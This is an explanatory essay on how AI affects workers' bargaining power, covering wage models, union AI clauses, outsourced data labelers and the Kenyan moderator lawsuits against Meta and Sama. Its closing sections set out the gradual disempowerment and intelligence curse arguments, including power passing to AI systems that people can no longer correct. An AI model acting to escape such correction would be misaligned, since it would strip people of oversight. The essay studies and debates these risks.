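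They also argue that if technology were the main cause, workers should have suffered most when it advanced fastest. But in the late 1990s, wages rose for most workers because unemployment was low, even as the internet spread and productivity growth sped up. Employment has shifted between occupations about half as fast since 2000 as it did between 1940 and 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of displacement. And since 2000, the employment rate of people with only a high school education has fallen sharply in the United States but risen in Germany and Britain, where employers had access to the same machines.

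This is good evidence that past technology did not have to hurt workers, but weaker evidence about a technology that could do most of a person's job. Bivens and Zipperer concede that AI might be the exception, though they saw no sign of this in March 2024.

Their remedies fit into the bargaining formula. Unions raise β, while low unemployment and better unemployment insurance raise b. The objection is that a cheap substitute makes these remedies less effective. Suppose a union raises β from 0.5 to 0.8. Without AI, the bookkeeper's wage goes from $35 to $44. With an AI at $30, it goes from $25 to $28, and with an AI at $22, it goes from $21 to $21.60. Even with a β of 1, a union can't raise the wage above the cost of the AI. Raising b doesn't avoid this limit either, because once the worker's outside option exceeds the cost of the AI, the employer chooses the AI.

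A union can respond by bargaining over how the employer uses AI. If the contract forbids replacing people with it, the most the employer will pay goes back to $50 and the wage to $35. So Bivens and Zipperer are right that institutions can decide whether a substitute affects pay. But the union has to win that clause, which is easier while the employer still needs its members, and the employer may have to compete with firms that never signed one. The Teamsters of the 1950s could have refused a monitor because every truck needed a driver, but refusing to drive would not have stopped a fleet of driverless trucks.

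### The Turing Trap

If substitutes weaken workers, it matters whether AI developers build them. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that researchers and companies have pursued imitation too eagerly ever since. Machines that copy what people do compete with them, while machines that let people do something new, which Brynjolfsson calls augmentation, make people more valuable and keep them indispensable. For example, an entrepreneur will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. In the formula, if new software raises the value of the bookkeeper's work from $50 to $80 and the work still requires the bookkeeper, the wage rises from $35 to $50.

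Brynjolfsson argues that employees gain bargaining power from what they know. Much of the knowledge a business needs has always been in its employees' heads, where no employer can own or transfer it, and people who control an indispensable asset can command higher pay and a say in decisions. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can buy it, copy it and concentrate it in a few hands.

Society could still share the proceeds with people whose work it no longer needed, but they would struggle to stop anyone from later changing the arrangement and leaving them with little. In the trap Brynjolfsson describes, people without power have no way to improve their position. He means political as well as economic power, so his argument goes further than most labor economics.

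He also explains why people fall into the trap. Researchers are drawn to imitating human abilities because people prove that those abilities are possible. Managers find it simpler to replace a person with a machine at one task than to redesign the business. Brynjolfsson thinks this wastes much of the technology's value. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but none of the goods and medicine that people have invented since.

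The same technology often augments some workers and replaces others. The bulldozer augmented its driver and replaced a crew who dug with shovels. An AI that lets a beginner do an expert's work augments the beginner and gives the employer a cheaper alternative to the expert. This makes Brynjolfsson's advice to build complements harder to follow, because a developer would have to know whose bargaining position the product will strengthen.

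### Evidence from robots and software

The bargaining formula predicts that a machine can lower pay before anyone installs it. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, tested this with US survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each job. He found that the threat of automation lowered wages even where employers had not adopted the technology, and lowered them more where unions were denser. The formula predicts this larger drop for unions that can't keep the machine out, because their members had won higher pay to begin with. When a $30 AI becomes available, the wage of a worker with a β of 0.8 drops from $44 to $28, while that of a worker with a β of 0.2 drops only from $26 to $22.

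Byambasuren's results for German manufacturing between 1998 and 2018 contrast with Arnoud's. He compared districts by their exposure to industrial robots and found no significant average effect on the gap between what workers bring in and what they earn. But employers did gain power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. One possible reason for the contrast is that German workers have more say over how employers use machines. They often elect works councils, which share in day-to-day management decisions.

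*Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD working paper, supports the view that unions can protect pay, but with a risk to jobs. It estimates that if US union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine occupations might have kept pace with pay in low-wage occupations until 2015 instead of falling behind. However, higher pay in automatable jobs may increasingly mean fewer of them, as the formula predicts when a union holds wages above the cost of the machine.

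The threat of automation may also limit raises during booms. In the model in *Automation, Bargaining Power* (Leduc and Liu, 2024), firms have more incentive to automate in a boom, when workers could otherwise demand more. Pay therefore rises less than it would without the threat, and unemployment varies more over the business cycle.

For generative AI, the most detailed evidence of lost bargaining power comes from Azar and colleagues. They compared US occupations in fields such as finance, information and professional services before and after the release of ChatGPT. By 2025, median hourly pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure had fallen 4.9% relative to pay in those at the 10th percentile. They detected no difference in employment. Relative pay for new hires fell more, reaching a 10.8% decline by 2026. The losses were largest in junior positions, including those held by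 people over 40.

Azar and colleagues also examined workers' outside options. In highly exposed jobs, the rate at which people moved straight to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level, while moves into lasting non-employment did not change. Highly exposed workers also became less likely to leave over low pay, which implies that their employers gained monopsony power. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) similarly finds larger declines in job-finding and job-switching among workers highly exposed to AI.

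These are comparisons between occupations, so they can't show whether AI lowered pay overall. They also measure whether AI could do the work, not whether employers use it. The ADP payroll study by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found nearly the opposite pattern, with most of the adjustment so far in employment and little in base pay. The difference may be partly because employers rarely cut existing employees' salaries, so weaker bargaining power appears first in offers to new hires. That would not account for the 4.9% gap in median pay, which covers existing employees too. The evidence that AI is already weakening the bargaining power of workers who keep their jobs is therefore suggestive but unsettled.

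A threat can also work if workers only believe it. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, and those who use AI at work see a 25% chance. Yet the paper found no significant effect on layoffs or job postings in exposed occupations. In the formula, a bookkeeper who wrongly believes that a $30 AI could do the job might settle for $25. Hartley and colleagues did not ask whether frightened workers demand less pay, so the effect on wages remains a conjecture.

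Fear could instead lead workers to organize. Golin and Rauh found in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that US workers who were more afraid of losing their jobs to robots or AI were more inclined to join a union. But intending to join a union is easier than winning a contract. Byambasuren also cites research from Denmark in which the threat of moving work abroad reduced union membership.

### Contracts that limit AI

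Some unions have bargained over AI directly. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, made AI a central issue in a strike. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that under the resulting agreement, writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to and must tell them when material it gives them came from AI. The agreement did not settle whether studios may train models on writers' work, a significant omission because training on scripts is one way for a studio to get a cheaper substitute for writers.

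Unionized journalists at the news agency Reuters won a tentative contract with a 12% raise and limits on AI by threatening to strike. They voted overwhelmingly to authorize a strike in November 2026, after a year of negotiations, and reached the deal in December, according to Lindsay (2026), in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*. Other employers have been reluctant to accept AI protections. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) covers two unions that brought AI into their contract talks and an arbitration ruling that showed this reluctance.

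The wording of a contract clause determines which kind of loss it prevents. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, quoted in a toolkit by the teachers' union AFT (2026), bars the university from eliminating union positions through layoffs "as a direct result" of generative AI. This protects people who already have jobs, but it may not stop the university from leaving a post empty when someone retires. In the ADP data, employers appear to reduce staff in exposed jobs mostly by hiring fewer young people. The health care company Kaiser Permanente and its unions instead agreed to give workers a say in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*.

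All of these protections depend on having a union. Freelancers, subcontractors and employees of non-union firms may get nothing from them, and many of the people who label data for AI are in that position.

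## Data workers: needed but weakly placed

The worker who labeled photographs of planks for the furniture factory's sawing machine was doing *annotation*, the best-known kind of data work. People do other kinds at nearly every stage of building and running an AI system. Before training starts, they write new examples and throw out unusable ones. During training, they compare a model's answers and pick the better one, which lets developers steer the model toward answers people prefer. Once customers are using the system, workers check its output, and their corrections help train the next version. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, also describes *AI impersonation*, where a person mimics the model to cover for the system when it fails, which also produces more training data.

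Content moderators, who decide which posts a social network should remove, are also data workers, because companies use their decisions to train automatic filters (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, 2025). *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that preparing and evaluating data takes up to 80% of the time spent on an AI project.

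In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave such labor that name because customers seldom know it exists. They surveyed and interviewed people in the United States and India who took jobs from four online platforms. They argue that the work persists because of a "paradox of automation's last mile". Each advance in AI encourages companies to offer something the software can't yet do reliably, and people fill the gap until it can. On this account, any particular job is temporary, but AI keeps creating new ones of the same kind.

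AI companies often buy this work from intermediaries. One kind is a platform such as Appen or Clickworker, where people sign up as independent providers and take small tasks one at a time. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that most workers get their tasks this way. The other is a *business process outsourcing* (BPO) company, the kind of firm that also runs call centers and has offices and human supervisors. When a Facebook user in Africa reported a violent video, for example, Facebook's owner, Meta, usually sent the complaint to a moderator in Nairobi employed by Sama, a contractor based in San Francisco. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama at one time did most of Facebook's moderation for the continent.

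Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 firms in this business and traced their operations to 43 of Africa's 55 countries. The firms' clients are mostly North American and European. Some workers' contracts list them as customer service representatives, so even their job titles don't connect them with AI.

### A harm that needs no better AI

In the ethicists' causal model, data workers' low pay has four causes. A few large companies buy much of the work, and they do so through contractors, so the company with the money is not the legal employer. Confidentiality agreements hide the conditions, and labor law in the workers' countries protects them poorly. None of these causes depends on AI improving, so the model predicts that pay would stay just as low if AI research stopped, for as long as companies kept buying labels. It also predicts that better contracts or laws would help, however fast AI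 advanced.

The client decides the length of the contract and the content of the work. A contractor with one dominant customer is therefore in much the same position toward that customer as its workers are toward the contractor, which economists would recognize as a form of monopsony. If the contractor raises wages, it has to absorb the cost or ask the client for more money, and the client may go elsewhere. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract. It had tried to persuade Meta to stay, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

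Secrecy makes it harder for workers to do anything about this. Workers can hardly tell whether their employer has broken a contract if they have no copy of it, and confidentiality agreements make it risky to discuss their work with colleagues. Tighanimine and colleagues worked with content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria who had signed confidentiality agreements without receiving copies. The researchers turned to European data protection law, which lets people demand the personal data an organization holds about them, normally within a month. The law can also protect people outside Europe if their employer sends their data into or out of Europe. In four cases, workers used it to obtain contracts and confidentiality agreements that their employers had never given them. The contracts did not tell them what the work would involve.

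Tighanimine and colleagues compare content moderators to early coal miners, who were also badly paid, insecurely employed and out of sight, and whose unions later helped create modern labor law. They use the comparison to argue that AI is less exceptional than its makers suggest, and that ordinary labor rights would fit it well enough.

Some evidence suggests that outside pressure can improve conditions. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, at first found that Sama met none of its standards on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but its score fell to 3 in the next evaluation. The improvement followed scrutiny rather than any change in technology, as the ethicists' model predicts, but the later drop suggests that voluntary reforms may not last.

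### What workers report

Pidoux and colleagues wrote an online questionnaire with officers of the African Content Moderators Union, who sent it out through their network. They received 81 responses between August 2024 and March 2025. Nearly all the respondents had moderated content, and most of those who named an employer had worked for Sama. Respondents could skip any question, so the totals vary between questions.

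Of the 58 who answered the question about pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, while average earnings in Kenya were $590. Fifteen of 63 respondents had contracts shorter than three months, and another seven had no contract. Of the 62 who gave their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day. Low pay was the most common complaint, but 52 of 63 also feared reprisals if they spoke up, and 47 listed sudden termination as a problem.

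The union's network probably reached more people with grievances than a random sample would have, and 67 of the 81 respondents were out of work when they answered. Pidoux and colleagues call the survey exploratory, and they know of no official statistics on African data workers to compare it with. The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist, but it is a poor guide to how common they are.

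In Data Workers' Inquiry, by contrast, data workers choose the questions, study their own workplaces for two to four months, are paid for all their hours, and publish the results as essays, podcasts, comics or films. The project covers nine countries on five continents. Its leader, the sociologist Milagros Miceli, had spent years doing conventional fieldwork. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls young people labeling data in the slums of Buenos Aires and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria labeling satellite images for drones. According to its *Methodology*, the project recruits people who already belong to unions, works councils, communities or advocacy groups. These workers know the work far better than a visiting researcher could, but recruiting this way is likely to miss contented workers and those too isolated to have joined a group.

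### Four years in the Kenyan courts

The best-documented attempt to hold an AI company responsible for its contractor's workers began in May 2022, when former moderator Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Kenya. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting. The companies' lawyers sought an order barring him from speaking to the press, and about 80 nonprofits supported him, according to a March 2026 overview by Toussaint Nothias of New York University.

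In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi moderation center. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and many of them were left without work permits. In March, 183 moderators sued, saying that the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Sama has called Motaung's allegations inaccurate.

Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not registered in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya held that Meta was their "true employer". Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the moderators, believed this was the first such ruling in the world. Nothias explains that the judge based the ruling partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software to review posts. The judge also issued interim orders for Sama to keep paying the moderators and for them to receive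 psychiatric care. Mediation followed but collapsed in October. The moderators considered the offer too low, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023), and their lawyer accused the companies of stalling.

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, but it lifted the orders that had kept them in their jobs. As Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, the judges thought it unfair to have issued those orders without first hearing the companies.

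On February 12, 2026, allAfrica reported that the labor court had postponed the rulings due that day in both cases. In April, allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favor of 187 former moderators. The ruling does not seem to have settled the matter. In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, was still calling for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Another 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings in a separate suit (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

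The rulings contradict the idea that a company can avoid an employer's duties by hiring workers through a contractor. But the April 2026 ruling came about three years after the 183 moderators sued, and many data workers have contracts that run out within months. A right that takes years to enforce does little to help them negotiate their pay.

Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs for unemployed young people, which gives it reason to be careful with Meta. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government has effectively taken the company's side. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that the contractor took its problem to the President after being sued.

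### Why being needed gives them so little

Data workers have little economic leverage even though AI companies need them, because a company can need a kind of work without needing any of the people who currently do it.

Suppose 1,000 annotators are working on a contract with 200 working days left, and ask for another $5 a day each. The raise would cost $1 million in total. Every missing annotator costs the AI company $50 a day in delayed work. It needs the labels equally badly in all four of these invented strikes:

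| Who strikes | Days until the company can replace them | Days they can afford to strike | Most the strike can cost the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5 | 60 | $250,000 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 100 of them | 60 | 60 | $300,000 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 60 | $3 million |

Only the last strike would cost the company more than the raise. In the first, the annotators are too easy to replace; in the second, they run out of savings; and in the third, too few of them take part. A real company might give in sooner to avoid bad publicity, or refuse even a cheap demand to discourage the next one, but the annotators would still need to overcome all three problems at once.

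Data workers are usually short of all three. Nobody could move the coal away from coal miners, but a client can move a labeling contract to another country, where the workers may never learn that there was a dispute. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes annotators whom the industry treats as distant, interchangeable units of labor. Even a rare skill helps only if the buyer wants it badly. Few people can moderate posts in some African languages, but Pidoux and colleagues note that platforms spend little or nothing on moderation in those languages, so the scarcity gives workers less leverage than it might seem.

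What annotators produce further weakens their position. A walkout by the sawyers in the furniture factory cuts off the company's supply of sawn planks, but a company whose annotators walk out loses only future labels. It keeps every label they have already made and can go on using the models it trained on them.

*Digital Labor* (2025), a literature review, finds that scattered and insecure work makes organizing difficult. Short contracts are a particular problem, because an employer facing a strike by people on three-month contracts can wait and decline to renew them. Migrant workers whose contracts aren't renewed may also lose the right to stay in the country. A strike at a contractor doesn't necessarily put pressure on the company that could afford the raise. Tighanimine and colleagues add that contractors, unlike famous technology companies, have little reputation to protect. By contrast,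 the Reuters journalists who won limits on AI by threatening to strike were negotiating with a well-known employer.

All of these conditions depend partly on the law, which determines who counts as the employer, whether a contract can simply lapse, and whether contract workers may join a union. Kenyan workers have made progress in the courts. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal held that employers can't use repeated short-term contracts to deny people the rights of permanent staff (Kamau, 2026, *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*). The case concerned county employees, but the reasoning could help moderators. Another ruling lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

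Workers have also organized despite the obstacles. More than 150 moderators voted in May 2023 to form a union, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC), and Kenyan data labelers have their own association. So far they have won rulings, recovered documents and attracted public attention, but there is little sign of a collective agreement with an AI company. All five union officers who worked with Pidoux and colleagues have left the contractors that employed them, and they believe they lost their jobs because of their advocacy.

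### Striking with data

If withholding labor is difficult, people might withhold data instead. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines *data leverage* as the power people have because computing technologies depend on their data. The paper focuses on the general public rather than paid annotators, since the public's clicks, ratings and posts feed search engines and recommendation systems. People could withhold or delete their data (a *data strike*), supply misleading data, or give their data to a competitor.

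Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that additional data usually has diminishing returns. Suppose ten times as much data halves a model's error rate. Withholding half of the data would then raise the error rate by about 23%, but withholding a random tenth would raise it by only about 3%, so a small strike would be barely noticeable. They suggest targeted strikes instead, such as deleting ratings for a single film genre or recruiting the users whose data matters most. Deletion also works better if the company has to retrain its models afterward. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

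Paid data workers would find most of this hard to copy. They generally can't take back labels they have delivered. They could deliver wrong ones, but contractors check accuracy and may cut workers' pay or dismiss them for errors. Data leverage better suits people who still control something an AI company wants. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that researchers, journalists and artists form joint ventures to negotiate over the right to train AI on their work. It also argues that AI safety advocates should support such bargaining because it would keep power from concentrating in a few AI companies.

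### Better than the alternatives

Defenders of outsourcing argue that data work, even if it pays badly by American standards, is better than the other jobs available. BHRRC notes that Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, defended the company's pay in this way, objecting to wages substantially above local levels.

The argument may well be right about many workers, but it doesn't show that they have bargaining power. In the wage formula from the bookkeeper example, any deal that both sides accept leaves the worker at least as well off as the outside option would. Suppose an annotator's work is worth $10 an hour to the client and the best local alternative pays $1.50. If the annotator earns $2, the job pays a third more than the alternative, but the annotator gets only 50 cents of the $8.50 to be divided, or about 6%. Because the alternatives are so poor, the job is the best one available and the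 worker is in a very weak position.

It also matters whether people know what they are accepting. Motaung's lawsuit alleges that Sama's advertisements misled applicants about the work. A job that looks better than the alternatives may not be better if it causes lasting psychological harm. Of Pidoux and colleagues' 63 respondents, 54 reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support.

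The argument is stronger as a warning about remedies. If better protection in one country leads clients to move the work to another, the annotator loses the $2 job and goes back to $1.50. Scale AI, an American data company, left Kenya and Nigeria without warning or paying its workers, according to press reports cited by Tighanimine and colleagues. That risk is a reason to place duties on the client, wherever it buys the work, as the moderators' lawsuits try to do. Pidoux and colleagues cite earlier research in which contractors improved conditions when clients demanded it.

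### When AI does the labeling

Everything so far would be true even if AI never improved, but AI can increasingly do data work itself, which raises the economists' concern as well. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human raters with a model that used a list of written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk classify tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was more accurate on most of the tasks and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost. Simple text labeling has therefore had a cheap substitute for years, which, according to the wage formula, limits what people can charge for it.

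It is harder to say how many data workers have lost their jobs to AI. Sama laid off 1,108 workers after losing a client, so those layoffs are not evidence that AI took over the work. And if Gray and Suri are right, jobs that disappear in one place should reappear elsewhere as companies attempt harder tasks.

Some of the new jobs require much more education. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators while planning to enlarge its team of specialists tenfold. Specialists should be able to bargain for more, because they are scarcer and a doctor or lawyer has far better job options elsewhere than most annotators in Nairobi. But a degree alone does not bring this advantage. All five of the African union's officers have degrees, and their employers paid them at rates for work that requires no degree.

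Expertise may not bring security either. WIRED reported the same month that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had dismissed more than 200 people who rated the answers of Google's AI, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Many of them had advanced degrees. Internal documents suggested that the raters had been helping to train a system to rate answers automatically. Expert annotators are paid for knowledge that they are transferring to the client. A lawyer who is paid well to grade a model's legal answers is helping to make lawyers easier to replace, first in grading and perhaps later in legal work.

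## The argument that citizens lose leverage over firms and states

Data workers have little leverage even over companies that need their labor. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that if companies and governments could do without human labor altogether, everyone would lose leverage as well as wages, because firms and states look after people partly out of dependence on them.

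### Five premises

The argument comes down to five premises:

1. Firms and states serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. AI can end that dependence by doing the work better or more cheaply.
3. As the dependence ends, voting and other deliberate forms of control weaken too.
4. Losing influence over one institution makes it easier to lose influence over others.
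5. The loss may be impossible to reverse.

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they get much of what they want without such effort. Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay and customers have earned money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *implicit alignment* for this tendency of institutions to produce what people want, whether or not the institutions are just. They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

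Schooling shows how implicit alignment could disappear. Suppose a government spends $10,000 training a worker, who then earns an extra $4,000 a year for ten years. With a 30% tax, the government collects $12,000 and gains $2,000, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the worker has a reason to pay for the training. Now suppose AI can do most of what the training teaches, so it adds only $1,000 a year to the worker's pay. The government collects $3,000 and loses $7,000. It no longer has a financial reason to pay for the training, though it may still do so because voters like schools or its leaders think it is right.

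Competition would end firms' and states' dependence on human labor. A firm whose managers approve every decision may lose customers to one whose AI systems decide in seconds, and a government with slow human administrators may fall behind its rivals. Employers also have to pay people a minimum wage, keep them safe and pay taxes on their wages, while few such rules apply to AI. Expectations speed up the shift to AI. If students believe AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will need AI because accountants are scarce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar spiral, in which companies need ever more AI to keep pace with operations that AI already runs, while people lose the skills to take back control.

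### What firms and states need people for

Companies need people as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and people earn most of that money by working. If wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what wage earners want and more reason to serve whoever has the money. Strikes lose their force, and a boycott by people with little to spend costs a company little. People may also let AI systems choose more of their remaining purchases.

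A state that relies on income tax does better when its citizens are healthy, educated and productive. If most of its revenue comes from AI companies, it has more reason to look after those companies. Kulveit and colleagues support this part of the argument mainly with history, including the example of *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens.

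Governments also need soldiers and police, which protects citizens in two ways. A government that recruits its forces from the population can't mistreat that population too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. If a ruler needs 5,000 soldiers to clear the streets of the capital and only 200 in the whole army would fire on the crowd, the order fails. But if those 200 can direct enough armed drones to do the job, it succeeds, even though nobody in the army has become more willing to shoot. Better surveillance might also let the ruler arrest the organizers before a crowd forms.

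Civilian officials also provide this protection, though less dramatically. They use judgment in applying even rigid laws, and they can object to instructions they think are wrong. AI systems that their owners can control don't build rival power bases or defy their superiors out of conviction, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the reasons governments would want them.

Elections continue, but according to the paper, votes give citizens less influence because politicians come to rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, while citizens find the results too complicated to judge. A government also risks less by ignoring voters when it doesn't need them for anything else. And AI systems may produce much of the news and entertainment that shape voters' opinions.

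Culture also matters to the argument because ideologies used to need people to spread them, so one that ruined its followers died out with them. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves and to people, an ideology could keep spreading despite the harm it does to people.

Institutions might keep each other in check, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence works equally well in the other direction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes to smoking. In the same way, a company that profits from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that let it replace more of them. This makes the fourth premise plausible, but governments in many countries did eventually restrict smoking, so two-way influence alone doesn't determine which side will win.

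### Comfortable but without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, or even get richer, but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure basic needs.

In a hypothetical economy that produces $100, people spend $70. Years later it produces $1,000, and people spend $140. If prices haven't changed, they are twice as rich, but they are relatively disempowered because the share of the economy that caters to them has fallen from 70% to 14%. Now suppose that data centers and automated factories have been bidding for the same land and energy, and the price of necessities has tripled. The $140 then buys a third less food and housing than the $70 did. If that continues, people become disempowered in absolute terms too, even though the economy has grown tenfold.

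Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways thriving but who have little influence over the countries they live in. They compare absolute disempowerment to the position of cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor control.

Many people might accept the first outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, is the most detailed critique of the argument, and it challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that really shared their goals might govern better, so refusing to hand it control could be a grave mistake.

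Delegation alone doesn't make people powerless. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice without understanding it is still free to find another surgeon. Davidson's point is a good one wherever people keep that freedom. It is weaker against the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people could not correct the AI's goals if these turned out to be slightly wrong, or if people's own goals changed.

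### When the state pays everyone

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would still be dependent if governments taxed AI and gave them the money, which is the obvious remedy for lost wages. They would depend on the state instead of the economy, just as the state's own reasons for looking after them were weakening.

Suppose the furniture town's council, now funded by its tax on the machines, sends every household a monthly check. The council can withhold the check, but the residents have nothing left to withhold except their votes. The state has therefore escaped its citizens' economic leverage and gained economic leverage over them.

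The same problem arises when people try to protect culture. If the state regulates AI-generated content to prevent manipulation, it gains power over what citizens read and hear. Giving citizens more direct control over the state instead also gives more control to anyone who can manipulate their opinions.

Instead of a monthly check, Davidson suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a single sum of money. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. Households would then have an income of their own that did not depend on the government approving new payments every year.

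This would help, since confiscating property is usually harder than cutting a benefit. But Kulveit pointed out in the discussion below Davidson's essay that investments are worth something only while the state enforces property rights. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today, when people's savings already depend on the state. Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas people without wages to fall back on could be left with nothing after one successful theft.

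The burden-shifting claim is therefore right that citizens would depend on the state, but it does little to predict how governments would use that dependence. A state that could cut off its citizens might never do so, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would have to rely on its restraint. The claim does not justify leaving displaced workers without money, which would give them even less influence.

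### The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus their version of the argument on elites. They say "powerful actors" such as states and large companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the powerful by voting them out or revolting. AI that replaces labor removes the first reason, and Drago and Laine think it weakens the second.

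The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have a reason to prepare for a time when they will need productive citizens again, whereas AI keeps improving. Even an oil state also needs people to run its army and bureaucracy, and AI could do that work instead.

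They also answer the common argument that people will always want some jobs done by other people. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but parents without wages can't pay for one, and a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay on their behalf. The economists' models of full automation leave room for such human services but don't specify who would fund them.

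Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold if taxes on AI companies and their suppliers grew to a share of government revenue like that of oil, which provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A large share from AI would confirm the argument only if worse schools, weaker rights or less attention to voters followed, because on its own it would show only that the state had a new source of money.

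Drago and Laine concede that oil hasn't harmed citizens everywhere. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and Oman's rulers expanded public services under the threat of revolt. They doubt that citizens could still win concessions as Oman's did, because AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. They conclude that a country probably has to be democratic already when labor-replacing AI arrives if its citizens are to avoid similar harm.

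Governments spend heavily on retired people, partly because retirees vote, so a state can support people whose work no longer brings in revenue. But those governments still need workers, and the workers expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would protect an entire population that no longer worked, and the argument in both works depends heavily on the answer.

*The Intelligence Curse* is more specific than *Gradual Disempowerment* about who would neglect people and why. To prevent this, Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps people economically valuable and stops anyone from monopolizing AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on limiting AI's influence and strengthening democratic institutions. The two works are not entirely independent because David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, reviewed drafts of Drago and Laine's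 essays.

### A few people, or nobody

Drago and Laine mostly describe power passing from the many to the few. Kulveit and colleagues think power could also pass to AI systems, so that even presidents and chief executives lose it. Davidson finds a shift to the few believable, but a shift to AI systems much less so.

His main reason is that people own things. If AI systems earn no wages, the income they generate goes to their human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among them could push their pay down to the cost of running them, since companies can quickly make more copies, and this would leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax whatever the AIs earned. In each case some people stay rich and can pay for the goods, culture and policies they want.

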